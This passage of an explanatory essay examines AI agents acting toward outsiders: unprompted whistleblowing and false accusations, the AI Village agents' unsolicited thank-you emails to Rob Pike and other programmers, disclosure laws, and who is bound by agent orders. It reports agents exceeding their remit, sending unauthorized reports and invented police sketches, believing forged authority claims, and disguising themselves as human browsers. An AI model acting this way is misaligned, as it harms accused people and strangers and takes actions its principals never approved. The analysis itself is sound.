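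Readers can't tell from Tom's posts whether the agent thought of complaining itself, its owner mentioned the idea in passing, or he told it what to write. The owner's "might have" suggests that even he wasn't sure. The agent's claim that it acted freely doesn't settle the question, because it would write the same thing if its owner wanted a story about an independent machine.

A complete record of the agent's conversations would usually show whether the owner asked for the accusation. But the owner normally holds that record and has a stake in the answer. An owner facing a defamation complaint has reason to deny knowing about the accusation, and one promoting the agent may want it to seem more independent than it is. Reports of agents acting on their own initiative therefore deserve some suspicion unless, as with Anthropic's tests, whoever makes the claim can show what the agent had read.

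It makes little difference to the accused whether the accusation was the agent's idea or a person's. Shambaugh's name was attached to the charge either way. A false report to the FBI at least goes to staff who screen reports, but a future employer can find a blog post that nobody has checked.

### Should an agent ever report on its own?

There is a serious argument for letting agents report grave harm. If the documents in the drug trial had been real, staying silent could have led to deaths. Large frauds usually need the cooperation of many employees, any of whom may talk. If a company gives their work to agents that never report anything, it needs fewer people to keep quiet, and it no longer employs the clerk who might have noticed that deaths were missing from the trial's records.

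Slavkovik and colleagues add that machines can monitor far more data than people can. They point to the programs that ask website visitors for permission to collect their data. Researchers have found sites collecting data without permission. A reporting function could alert the company, then an auditor, and finally the users and the regulator. The company knows what its software does and its users generally don't, so an agent that reports on the company would help the weaker side.

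However, an agent usually sees only a small part of the situation. The pharmaceutical company's lawyers might already have reported the memo, or a trainer might have written it for a course on fraud. A human analyst could ask a colleague, but the agent has only a folder and a user's question. Anthropic calls the behaviour undesirable, citing privacy and models' inability to reliably recognise severe wrongdoing from the information they can usually get.

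Even a fairly accurate agent would mostly accuse the innocent, because grave wrongdoing is rare. Suppose agents read the files of a million firms, 100 of which are hiding grave wrongdoing. If the agents report nine in ten of the guilty firms and one in a thousand of the innocent ones, they will send about 90 justified reports and 1,000 unjustified ones. Investigators would have to check every report, and each innocent firm accused would have to explain itself.

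A competitor of the baker's flour supplier could also email her agent a forged laboratory report so that the agent alerts the food inspectors. The email wouldn't need hidden instructions, so a prompt injection filter might miss it. Claudius and Seymour Cash believed a forged document about their own board, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authority more readily than Opus 5 did. Trusting a forged accusation is a slightly different mistake, but it also happens because the agent can't check what it is told.

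Finally, an agent can't be punished for a false report, whereas a person who knowingly makes one can be prosecuted. Investigators may also be unable to question the agent again, as they could an honest witness, because by the next day it may have lost the conversation in which it saw the evidence. Slavkovik and colleagues note that the law hasn't settled who is liable for a machine's wrongful report. It's also unclear whether EU whistleblower protections cover an engineer who builds a machine that reports correctly.

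Human whistleblowers, like agents, act on partial information and are sometimes wrong, and the police accept anonymous tips. But a person who reports an employer usually risks losing their job, which discourages careless accusations, while an agent faces no such risk and can write to four organisations in a single email.

Slavkovik and colleagues try to keep the benefits of such reports by setting rules for them. Their scheme protects a report only if the agent had privileged access to the information, the report alleges significant wrongdoing by the organisation that made or deployed the agent, and the reliable evidence does not contradict the claim. The agent must also use a channel approved in advance, starting with the organisation's compliance staff. It may go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter is urgent. The scheme excludes reports about users, and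 the researchers say this avoids "random snitching".

The vending agent's email would have failed the consistency check, because the agent's own instructions explained the fee. The drug-trial email is harder to classify. The planned destruction of the data might have justified skipping the compliance staff, and the FDA could have been an approved channel if someone had set it up as one. But the scheme doesn't allow reports to news organisations, so the copy to ProPublica would have broken the rules. A good forgery would probably pass the consistency check, because the check compares the claim with evidence that may itself be forged.

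The scheme also works poorly when executives are the wrongdoers, which is when agent reporting is most attractive. Executives choose the approved channels and can leave out the regulator. A law could require an outside channel, but someone would have to pay people to read the agents' reports.

The person who reviews a case before it is reported matters more than the rest of the design. OpenAI already works roughly this way when it reports its own users. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report that relies on the German newspaper *Bild*, describes a case in which the company's systems flagged a man's conversations about kidnapping and killing his former girlfriend. An employee then read them, the company informed the FBI, and a court later sentenced him to eight years' probation. Users may dislike having their conversations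 read, but a human had judged the threat and a known company was accountable for the report.

### What developers tell their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders once it has exhausted other options. For now, however, Anthropic asks Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option", on the grounds that Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise its concern with the people it works for and refuse to continue. Anthropic concedes that an exemplary human professional might sometimes do more.

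OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has a more general rule. Under its late-2025 version, models should stay within a scope that the user or developer has agreed to and avoid side effects that the user or developer wouldn't expect. An agent that sent an accusation from a user's mailbox without telling the user would break that rule, even if the accusation were true.

Prohibiting agents from reporting people unasked seems right for now, mainly because of the false alarms and the forgeries. An agent that found a genuine version of the drug-trial memo would then be allowed to tell only the people who wrote it. But refusing to help with the fraud still does some good, and a refusal based on a misunderstanding is much easier to put right than an email to the FDA.

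Developers can't rely on the prohibition alone, so they also advise operators. After the drug trial, Anthropic urged caution with instructions that invite bold action in ethically doubtful settings, which is easy advice to follow. With Opus 4.6, it went further and recommended against combining powerful tools with information that a reasonable person could take for evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing. This is harder to follow for auditors, law firms and hospital complaints departments, which handle such information every day and are among the organisations with the most documents for an agent to read.

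## Must outsiders agree to be contacted, or be told the sender is a machine?

On Christmas Day 2025, several of the world's best-known programmers received thank-you emails from AI agents. The agents belonged to the AI Village, whose organisers had given them the goal "Do random acts of kindness". The emails contained no accusations or requests, but one recipient, Rob Pike, wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

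### Random acts of kindness

Pike co-created the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's public records to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 emailed him. The agent found Pike's address in the record of a change to Go's code. It then opened Gmail in a browser and took four short sessions to fill in and send the email. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. After Pike, it started considering writing to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

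Other agents were doing the same. GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and added that no reply was needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to Rich Hickey, who created the Clojure language. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the Village's own summary, which mentions "hundreds of unsolicited emails" and complaints from van Rossum and the programmer Dan Abramov. The agents then began designing ways to ask for consent, including a prototype of a site where people could sign up.

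Pike was angry even though the email he received described his work correctly, came from "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system. His post was mostly about the money and equipment that the AI industry uses and the harm he thinks it does to society. In *Thanks AI!*, Hickey complained that the email he received expressed "an emotion unfelt".

People who get a thank-you note usually take it to mean that somebody thought of them and took the trouble to write. Nobody at Sage, the non-profit that runs the Village, had chosen Pike as a recipient, and the label on the email showed that a machine had written it. He might have liked the email better without the label, but only because he would have been misled into thinking a person had written it.

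Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* recalls that Pike himself once designed a program that posted on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and that many readers took it for a person. A rule that machines must identify themselves would have stopped that program but not the message to Pike, because Opus 4.5 was open about being an AI. Opus 4.5 also wrote to Pike at his own address, while the Usenet program posted to a group that people chose to read.

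### A person should decide

Willison thinks the organisers' real fault was letting their agents send unsolicited email to people without human review. The organisers wrote about the false statements in the agents' autumn emails, but he considers that the wrong concern, since agents will obviously make mistakes. He argues that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. In May 2026, after the Stockholm café's agent had sent the police an invented sketch, he wrote that operators should stay involved in outbound actions that affect other people, and that the sketch and the "EMERGENCY" emails to suppliers felt much worse to him than the thank-you notes.

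Under Willison's rule, a person must both choose the recipient and review the message, but an operator can easily do less. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp rise in emails that seem to come from a single prompt. The sender asks an AI to find 500 people, such as writers and video makers, who should hear about a new project, and to email each of them a customised message promoting it. The sender chose to contact strangers but probably never thought about any one of them. Willison's rule helps these recipients only if the sender has to consider each one separately. Much of its value is that few senders would bother, because doing this for 500 emails would be slow.

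Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the organisers had not properly considered the problem. He expected the emails to have wasted very little time. But the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email because reactions were worse than they had predicted. He conceded that they should probably have done this when the agents were writing to charities. He was right to concede this, because the organisers had published their account of some 300 attempted emails more than a month before Christmas.

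### Thirty seconds, many times over

Some commenters on the website Hacker News thought the anger was out of proportion. One, benatkin, called the email "nice enough", and another said he had received more meaningless ones from relatives.

This is hard to dispute for a single email, since Pike could have read and deleted it in 30 seconds. But if 500 operators each let an agent send him one message a week, he would lose more than four hours a week, although each operator could truthfully say that its own message took only 30 seconds. The burden would also fall unevenly, because agents told to thank great programmers will tend to pick the same people, as Opus 4.5's list suggests.

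People send unwanted email too, but the time it takes to write a personal message limits how many they send. An agent saves the sender most of that time but saves the reader none. If the sender is a relative, the recipient also knows them and can ask them to stop. According to the notice in Pike's email, the Village publishes its agents' conversations by default, so even a request to be left alone might have become public.

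The evidence that such messages are adding up is anecdotal. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier posted some of the emails he gets from agents. The software maker DB Pro had received only two such emails when it predicted that they would become normal and that inboxes would get worse. Public figures and businesses get more unsolicited email than most people, so their experience may not be typical.

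Not every email from an AI agent is a nuisance. *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agent that emailed Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who works on AI ethics, to ask about a recent paper of his. A philosopher of AI may well be glad to get a first email like that, though later ones may be less welcome.

Binksmith's stronger argument is that people need to know how agents behave in the real world. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to watch agents pursue open-ended goals. Andon Labs' experience supports his argument, since real customers at its shops exposed faults that its simulation had not. But an agent that can email real people "isn't sandboxed anymore", as AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent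 is* puts it, so the test loses one of its usual protections. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a UK government evaluation in July 2026 that also reached real people and organisations. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs.

The Village could have kept most of the realism by recruiting volunteers. If 200 programmers had agreed to receive whatever the agents sent, and the organisers had blocked email to anyone else, the agents could still have chosen whom to thank and what to write. The volunteers would have known about the experiment, but this would have mattered little because the organisers were studying the agents. It is harder to use volunteers to study how strangers react to an unexpected email from a machine.

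### What researchers owe the people they contact

Researchers who study people have dealt with similar conflicts for decades. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule generally requires them to get informed consent from their subjects. It applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines a human subject as a living person the researcher obtains information about. The Village wanted information about its agents, so Pike probably wouldn't count as a subject even if the rule applied to Sage.

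In 2021, researchers at Princeton University emailed websites under invented names to learn how they handled requests under privacy laws. The emails asked about the sites' procedures and cited the legal deadline for a reply. The university's ethics board had decided that the project didn't involve human subjects, because the questions were about websites. But people had to read the emails, and some owners of small sites took them for legal threats and consulted lawyers. The professor in charge apologised and discarded the data.

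Nobody seems to have paid a lawyer over the Christmas emails, but the Village's organisers, like the Princeton researchers, expected to cause little trouble and misjudged how strangers would react.

Where the Common Rule does apply, an ethics board can waive consent. The main conditions are that the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without it. Economists have sent employers fictitious job applications on this basis, to test whether applicants with certain names get fewer replies. Asking the employers first would have ruined the test, because they would have behaved better than usual. The Christmas emails carried little risk, but the organisers would struggle to meet the last condition because they could have asked for volunteers.

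No rule can require consent before every contact, because asking for consent is a contact. Research ethics boards instead review the invitation that researchers send to possible subjects. An operator could similarly have a person approve the first message to each stranger and let the agent continue only with those who answer. That reviewer would be less independent than an ethics board, since the operator wants the emails to go out.

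In ordinary trade, an outsider often gives permission in advance. A packaging firm that puts a sales address on its website wants enquiries, so the baker's agent is using the address as intended when it asks for the price of 500 boxes. Anyone with a little technical knowledge could find Pike's address in the code's records, but it was there to show who had made a change, not to invite email.

### Spam laws and a thank-you note

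American law lets a business email a stranger without permission. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers messages whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The sender must identify itself truthfully, use an honest subject line, make clear that the message is an advertisement, and give a postal address. It must also let recipients opt out, and must stop emailing them within ten business days of a request. California had passed a stricter law that year requiring consent, but the federal law overrode it, according to *Why you should consider sending earnest spam* on the marketing blog nair.sh. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email, but an ordinary recipient can't sue under the Act.

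The Christmas emails didn't advertise anything for sale, so the Act almost certainly doesn't cover them. Adding a pitch for the Village's online shop could have changed that. The Act treats an unlawful commercial email as a more serious violation if the sender used software to generate possible addresses by combining names, letters or numbers. In autumn, the Village's agents invented most of the addresses they wrote to. A firm whose sales agent did the same could have a legal problem, especially if the emails lacked a way to opt out.

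In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing emails to individuals, with an exception for existing customers who are offered similar products. Each country decides how much protection to give companies. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a commercial enquiry from a would-be buyer can count as advertising. It found that a car dealer who publishes a fax number implicitly agrees to receive offers for his cars, but that a small football club that published an email address had not agreed to enquiries about placing adverts on its website. An agent buying packaging for a baker could therefore ask German packaging firms for quotes, but it might need consent first to ask a small football club about buying advertising space.

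A thank-you note falls outside the European marketing rules as well, but data protection law can still apply. An organisation subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation needs a legal ground to look up and use a named person's address. It must tell the person where it got the address no later than its first message, and the person can object. These duties don't apply to someone acting for purely personal reasons, so they probably don't cover a private user whose agent thanks a favourite author.

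US law restricts phone calls more than emails. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the person's consent, except in an emergency, even if the caller isn't selling anything. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal trial courts need not follow the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but this one fits the Act's wording well. A person can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. An agent may therefore email an American programmer to thank her without asking first, but its operator may owe her damages if it calls her mobile to say the same thing.

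An older California rule would defeat the purpose of a phone agent if it applied. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a person must speak first on calls from an automatic dialling and announcing device, say who is calling and why, and ask whether the other person agrees to hear the recording. Lawmakers wrote the rule for recorded messages, so it may not apply to an agent that makes up its sentences during the call.

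### The European duty to disclose

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act doesn't use the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings, negotiate or buy things.

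Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people must build it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The duty to disclose whom the agent acts for is most open to challenge, because the Act's disclosure article requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system.

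Naming whoever the agent was acting for would have cleared up some confusion about the email Pike received at Christmas. The email mentioned the AI Village and gave its web address, but it gave the name of Anthropic's model as the sender. Willison saw several comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The Stockholm café's agent, which signed emails with employees' names, would not meet either requirement today.

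The Commission gives a label at the top of an email as an example of proper disclosure. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions isn't enough by itself, and neither is an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant". On the phone, the agent has to say that it is an AI at the start of the call. In the email Pike received, the notice came at the end. The sender's name, Claude Opus, appeared first, but someone who didn't recognize it might have read all six paragraphs before learning that an AI had written them.

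Providers don't have to disclose that the sender is a machine when this is obvious, but the Commission wants them to rely on this exception only when there is almost no doubt. A person may know that chatbots exist and still not recognise one in an email.

The duty also doesn't apply to AI text that a person has "properly reviewed and sent" as the main party to the conversation. If the baker reads her agent's draft and sends it herself, she can leave off the label, but merely being able to step in isn't enough. The exemption gives operators a reason to do what Willison asks. An unlabelled email is therefore supposed to have been read by a person before it was sent, although the recipient can't check.

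The duty rests on the provider. If the baker subscribes to a software firm's purchasing assistant, the firm has to build in the disclosure, and this part of the article places no separate duty on her. A company that develops an agent for its own use and runs it under its own name is the provider. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rule can complain to the national authority, so a person in Pike's position wouldn't have to depend on the operator's goodwill.

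Experiments like the Village may be exempt from the Act, which excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell a speaking machine from a human. A separate exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a public experiment that runs commercial models counts as purely scientific. If it does, outsiders depend on research ethics for protection, and they might not count as research subjects.

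### California's narrower rule

California's bot law is much easier to comply with. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. This applies only if the purpose is also to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

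The Christmas emails meet almost none of this test's conditions, because they were labelled, truthful and unconnected to any sale or election. An AI sales agent that posed as a person but described its product accurately might not break the law either, because it would deceive the buyer only about what it is. The law also may not cover email, since the text published by CalMatters defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, which describes a social network post better than a private message.

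A 2025 bill would have widened the law by requiring bots to disclose at first contact that they are bots and to answer truthfully when asked about it, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB410* (2025). The bill stalled in committee that August and never became law.

A different California law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). They may not pass off a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person could be fooled. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law protects customers seeking help from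 a big company. It does not cover a stranger contacted by a small firm's agent, and it excludes some communications between businesses.

### Agents that do not identify themselves

Before Article 50 applied, few developers had published a policy on disclosure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Firms that sell tools for building business agents generally left disclosure to their customers.

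The researchers conclude that most agents don't disclose by default that they are machines, which is a little stronger than their evidence. They read public documents and wrote to the developers, but only four developers sent substantive comments, and the researchers didn't test what the agents did. Some of the 21 agents may identify themselves even though this isn't documented. The figure also predates the European duty by seven months, and developers may have changed their products since.

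Websites can also struggle to tell whether a visitor is a machine. A browser sends each site a short text identifying the type of program, and the site also sees the IP address the request comes from. The developers of seven of the 30 agents published stable values for both, so sites could recognise those agents. Six agents presented themselves as the ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, much as a person would. Browser Use's maker advertised that the agent could get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human". Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they come from.

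Perplexity, which makes a browser agent called Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself. Perplexity's comparison is somewhat persuasive when the agent reads a public page, since a shop doesn't ask visitors who sent them. It's less so when the agent fills in a form or writes to the staff, because somebody then has to deal with the form or message.

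Disclosure puts the sender at a disadvantage, because a labelled email is easier to filter out. DB Pro expects senders to make their agents seem more human and recipients to use their own agents to detect them. A reader commenting on Schneier's post asked how people could encourage agents to keep identifying themselves. Replying to agents that identify themselves might help, but it would take up more of the time that Willison wants to protect.

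## Who is bound when an agent makes a promise or places an order?

The recipient of an email can learn from a label that a machine wrote it, but not whether anybody has to keep the promises in it. The best-known decision on that question concerns an Air Canada website chatbot that could answer questions but not book or buy anything.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline doesn't consider such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund within a week. An employee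 later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund.

According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". That was his interpretation of an argument the airline never explained. Taken literally, the argument would also have freed Air Canada from liability for information from its human staff.

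Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false or misleading statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

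He didn't decide that the chatbot had made a contract. That hardly mattered in this case, because the damages roughly matched the promised discount, but it would matter to a customer who hadn't yet spent anything. Suppose the baker's agent offers someone a €300 wedding cake for €30, and the baker corrects the price an hour later. The customer has lost nothing by relying on the offer, so she would recover no damages for misrepresentation. If she had accepted the offer and the law recognised a contract, she could demand the cake or the extra cost of buying one elsewhere.

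The tribunal handles small claims quickly and informally, and other courts don't have to follow its decisions. Rivers decided this case on written submissions, with no lawyer on either side. Air Canada relied on its standard conditions but never filed a copy, and it gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The decision is therefore little guide to whether a properly proved disclaimer would protect a company. Rivers also added the ticket prices of C$794.98 and C$845.38 incorrectly, getting C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and so awarded Moffatt C$10 too little.

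In a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially, though he expected many similar cases. Business Law Today treats it as a reminder that companies answer for their AI tools. The decision supports little more than that, and it leaves open what happens when software places an order.

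### Tools, not representatives

A company usually makes contracts through people who represent it. Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent has to be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and duties. A legal agent agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and owes them loyalty. If the agent claims authority it doesn't have when dealing with a supplier, the supplier can often sue the agent instead of the principal. The supplier can't sue an AI agent, which also has no money.

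Long before language models, lawmakers dealt with this question by treating a program's acts as those of the person who uses it. The main American example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, which Massachusetts has enacted (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button she knows will complete the purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

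The drafters were thinking of a stock system that reorders goods when supplies run low. They reasoned that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to interpret the definitions accordingly. An AI agent that orders boxes without human review fits the definition as it stands.

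Under Section 14, a party can't escape a contract merely because no human saw the deal. The section doesn't make every email from an agent a contract, and it has no rule for an agent that departs from its instructions. The Act's rule on errors protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. A baker who orders 5,000 boxes instead of 500 through a supplier's system can escape the order if the system gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly, she follows reasonable instructions for returning the boxes, and she hasn't used or otherwise benefited from them. If her own agent adds the extra zero, she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

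The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It's a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. In the guide published with it, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. An unexpected result isn't enough by itself to deny that attribution.

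A baker who subscribes to a purchasing assistant is probably bound when it orders boxes for her, even though a software firm runs it. According to the guide, it matters who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The software firm may well control more of the settings than the baker does, but she benefits from the order.

Even when an agent's order is attributed to the user, she may not have to pay for it. Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it. Some participants in the drafting thought existing law could handle such cases and worried that a special rule would interfere with it.

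The first condition may become harder to satisfy as people learn more about agents. Someone who has read a developer's report on its model's mistakes will struggle to argue that a mistake was unforeseeable. But the guide applies the test to the particular action, so knowing that agents sometimes err shouldn't count as expecting an order for ten times too many boxes. If courts treated general knowledge of errors as expecting a specific one, they would penalise principals for informing themselves.

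### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Applying Article 8 requires determining what the other party knew, which is difficult if that party was also using a program. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on this problem.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made most of the routine trades that kept it supplied with offers. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, which could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges. The exchange's list of offers began to empty. Its software flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed currency and might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

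The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software needed a price even when there were no offers to read. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had so programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Four of the five judges rejected both arguments. The software had accepted the price of 10 bitcoin as it was designed to. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which the majority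 did not consider a mistake about a term.

The majority also considered whose knowledge would have counted. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the contracts were formed. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. The answer to both was no, because he had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened.

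Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this excused too much. The morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", which showed that anyone who saw the prices would recognise an error at once. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have understood. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had yet relied on them to their detriment.

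The dissenting judge has the stronger argument on obvious errors. Under the majority's approach, a firm that automates its sales and doesn't look at them is safer than one whose clerk reads each order, because the clerk might notice a mistake. The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade this way and could have bargained for a right to review the results. That's persuasive for professional traders on an exchange, but a packaging firm that receives an email from an unknown bakery's agent hasn't agreed to such an arrangement.

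The majority's test is also hard to apply to AI agents. It was designed for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so the programmer's intentions are a fair guide to what the program will do. A company that trains a language model has never thought about the baker's boxes, and the baker, who has, wrote only a sentence describing what she wanted. The court also included the knowledge of whoever runs the program, which could cover her or the operator, but it did not need to decide how this would work for a system that chooses its own steps.

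AI agents may also leave evidence that older programs didn't. Suppose the supplier uses an agent to accept orders, and the agent writes in its reasoning that the quantity looks like a typing error but that the sale is worth having. If a human clerk thought this, a court would normally treat the clerk's knowledge as the supplier's. Under the *Quoine* test, the supplier could reply that no person knew. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on the state of mind behind automated actions but left the matter to judges. If a supplier can benefit from what its agent agrees to, it seems right to hold the supplier responsible for what the agent has plainly noted.

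### Three ways to divide the risk

Strict attribution makes the user bear the result of whatever the agent sends. This gives the user reason to set limits and test the agent, which the user is usually better placed to do than a supplier who sees only the finished order. The supplier can ship without investigating how the order came about, but it also has no reason to ask about an order that looks wrong. Customers would also have an incentive to talk an agent into a bargain that is bad for its user. Without any exception to the rule, the customers who got a vending machine agent to offer everything for $1 could have insisted on a Cybertruck at that price.

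Another approach treats the agent like an employee, whose unauthorised deals still bind the principal if the employee had apparent (or ostensible) authority. This authority depends on what the principal has said and done, so the principal has a reason to tell suppliers about any limits, and suppliers have a reason to check orders that exceed what someone in that position would normally decide. The agent can't create this authority by claiming to have it. When Luna, the agent running Andon Labs' shop, claimed to have signed the lease, that alone didn't give it power to sign anything else. But if Andon Labs had repeatedly paid for goods that Luna ordered, a supplier could reasonably have expected the company to pay again.

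The employee rule is harder to apply to software. Suppliers know roughly what a purchasing manager may decide, but there is no settled custom for AI agents, and what is reasonable to believe about them will change as they become more common. In *Quoine*, Mance raised the related question of whether the exchange could have had apparent authority to bind its customers to sell bitcoin they didn't own, but neither side had argued the point.

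The third approach, which can be added to either of the others, is to excuse the principal when the supplier knew of the error or should have known. It removes the profit from exploiting obvious mistakes, and a supplier with doubts will ask before it ships. The "should have known" standard requires suppliers to pay some attention to their orders, but a rule limited to actual knowledge would reward them for not looking, unless courts count deliberate blindness as knowledge, as Singapore's do. The third approach also gives careless principals some protection, and a supplier can't always be sure that an order will stand.

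Parties who trade regularly can settle much of this in advance, for example by agreeing that any order above €1,000 needs a telephone call. The European Law Institute is preparing standard clauses with UNCITRAL, but has not yet approved the working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). Such clauses work only if they are part of the contract. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found no contractual term that allowed it to do so.

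### Six thousand boxes

Suppose the baker tells her agent to order 600 cake boxes at €0.40 each. The agent emails the supplier from the bakery's address and orders 6,000, and the supplier ships them. The bill is €2,400 instead of €240, and she refuses to pay.

Under strict attribution she has bought 6,000 boxes, but she doesn't always owe the full price. If she refuses delivery, the supplier may have to resell the boxes and claim only what it lost. It can probably resell plain boxes, but not ones printed with the bakery's name.

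Treating the agent as an employee probably gives the same answer, because the baker connected it to her business mailbox and €2,400 isn't an extraordinary sum for a firm to spend on packaging. The answer would change if she had told the supplier that she confirms all orders above €500 herself. She would then not be bound to buy 6,000, and the supplier couldn't simply make her buy 600 instead, since nobody had ordered that number. She could still keep 600 and pay for them if the supplier agreed. If she used all 6,000, though, a court would probably conclude that she had accepted the order.

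A rule excusing obvious errors would help her only if the supplier could have noticed the error. An order for 6,000 boxes from a new customer may look ordinary. If the supplier had sold her 600 every three months for two years, it should have questioned a tenfold increase, and article 8 of the Model Law might protect her. Singapore's rule for void contracts would require proof that the supplier actually knew of the error.

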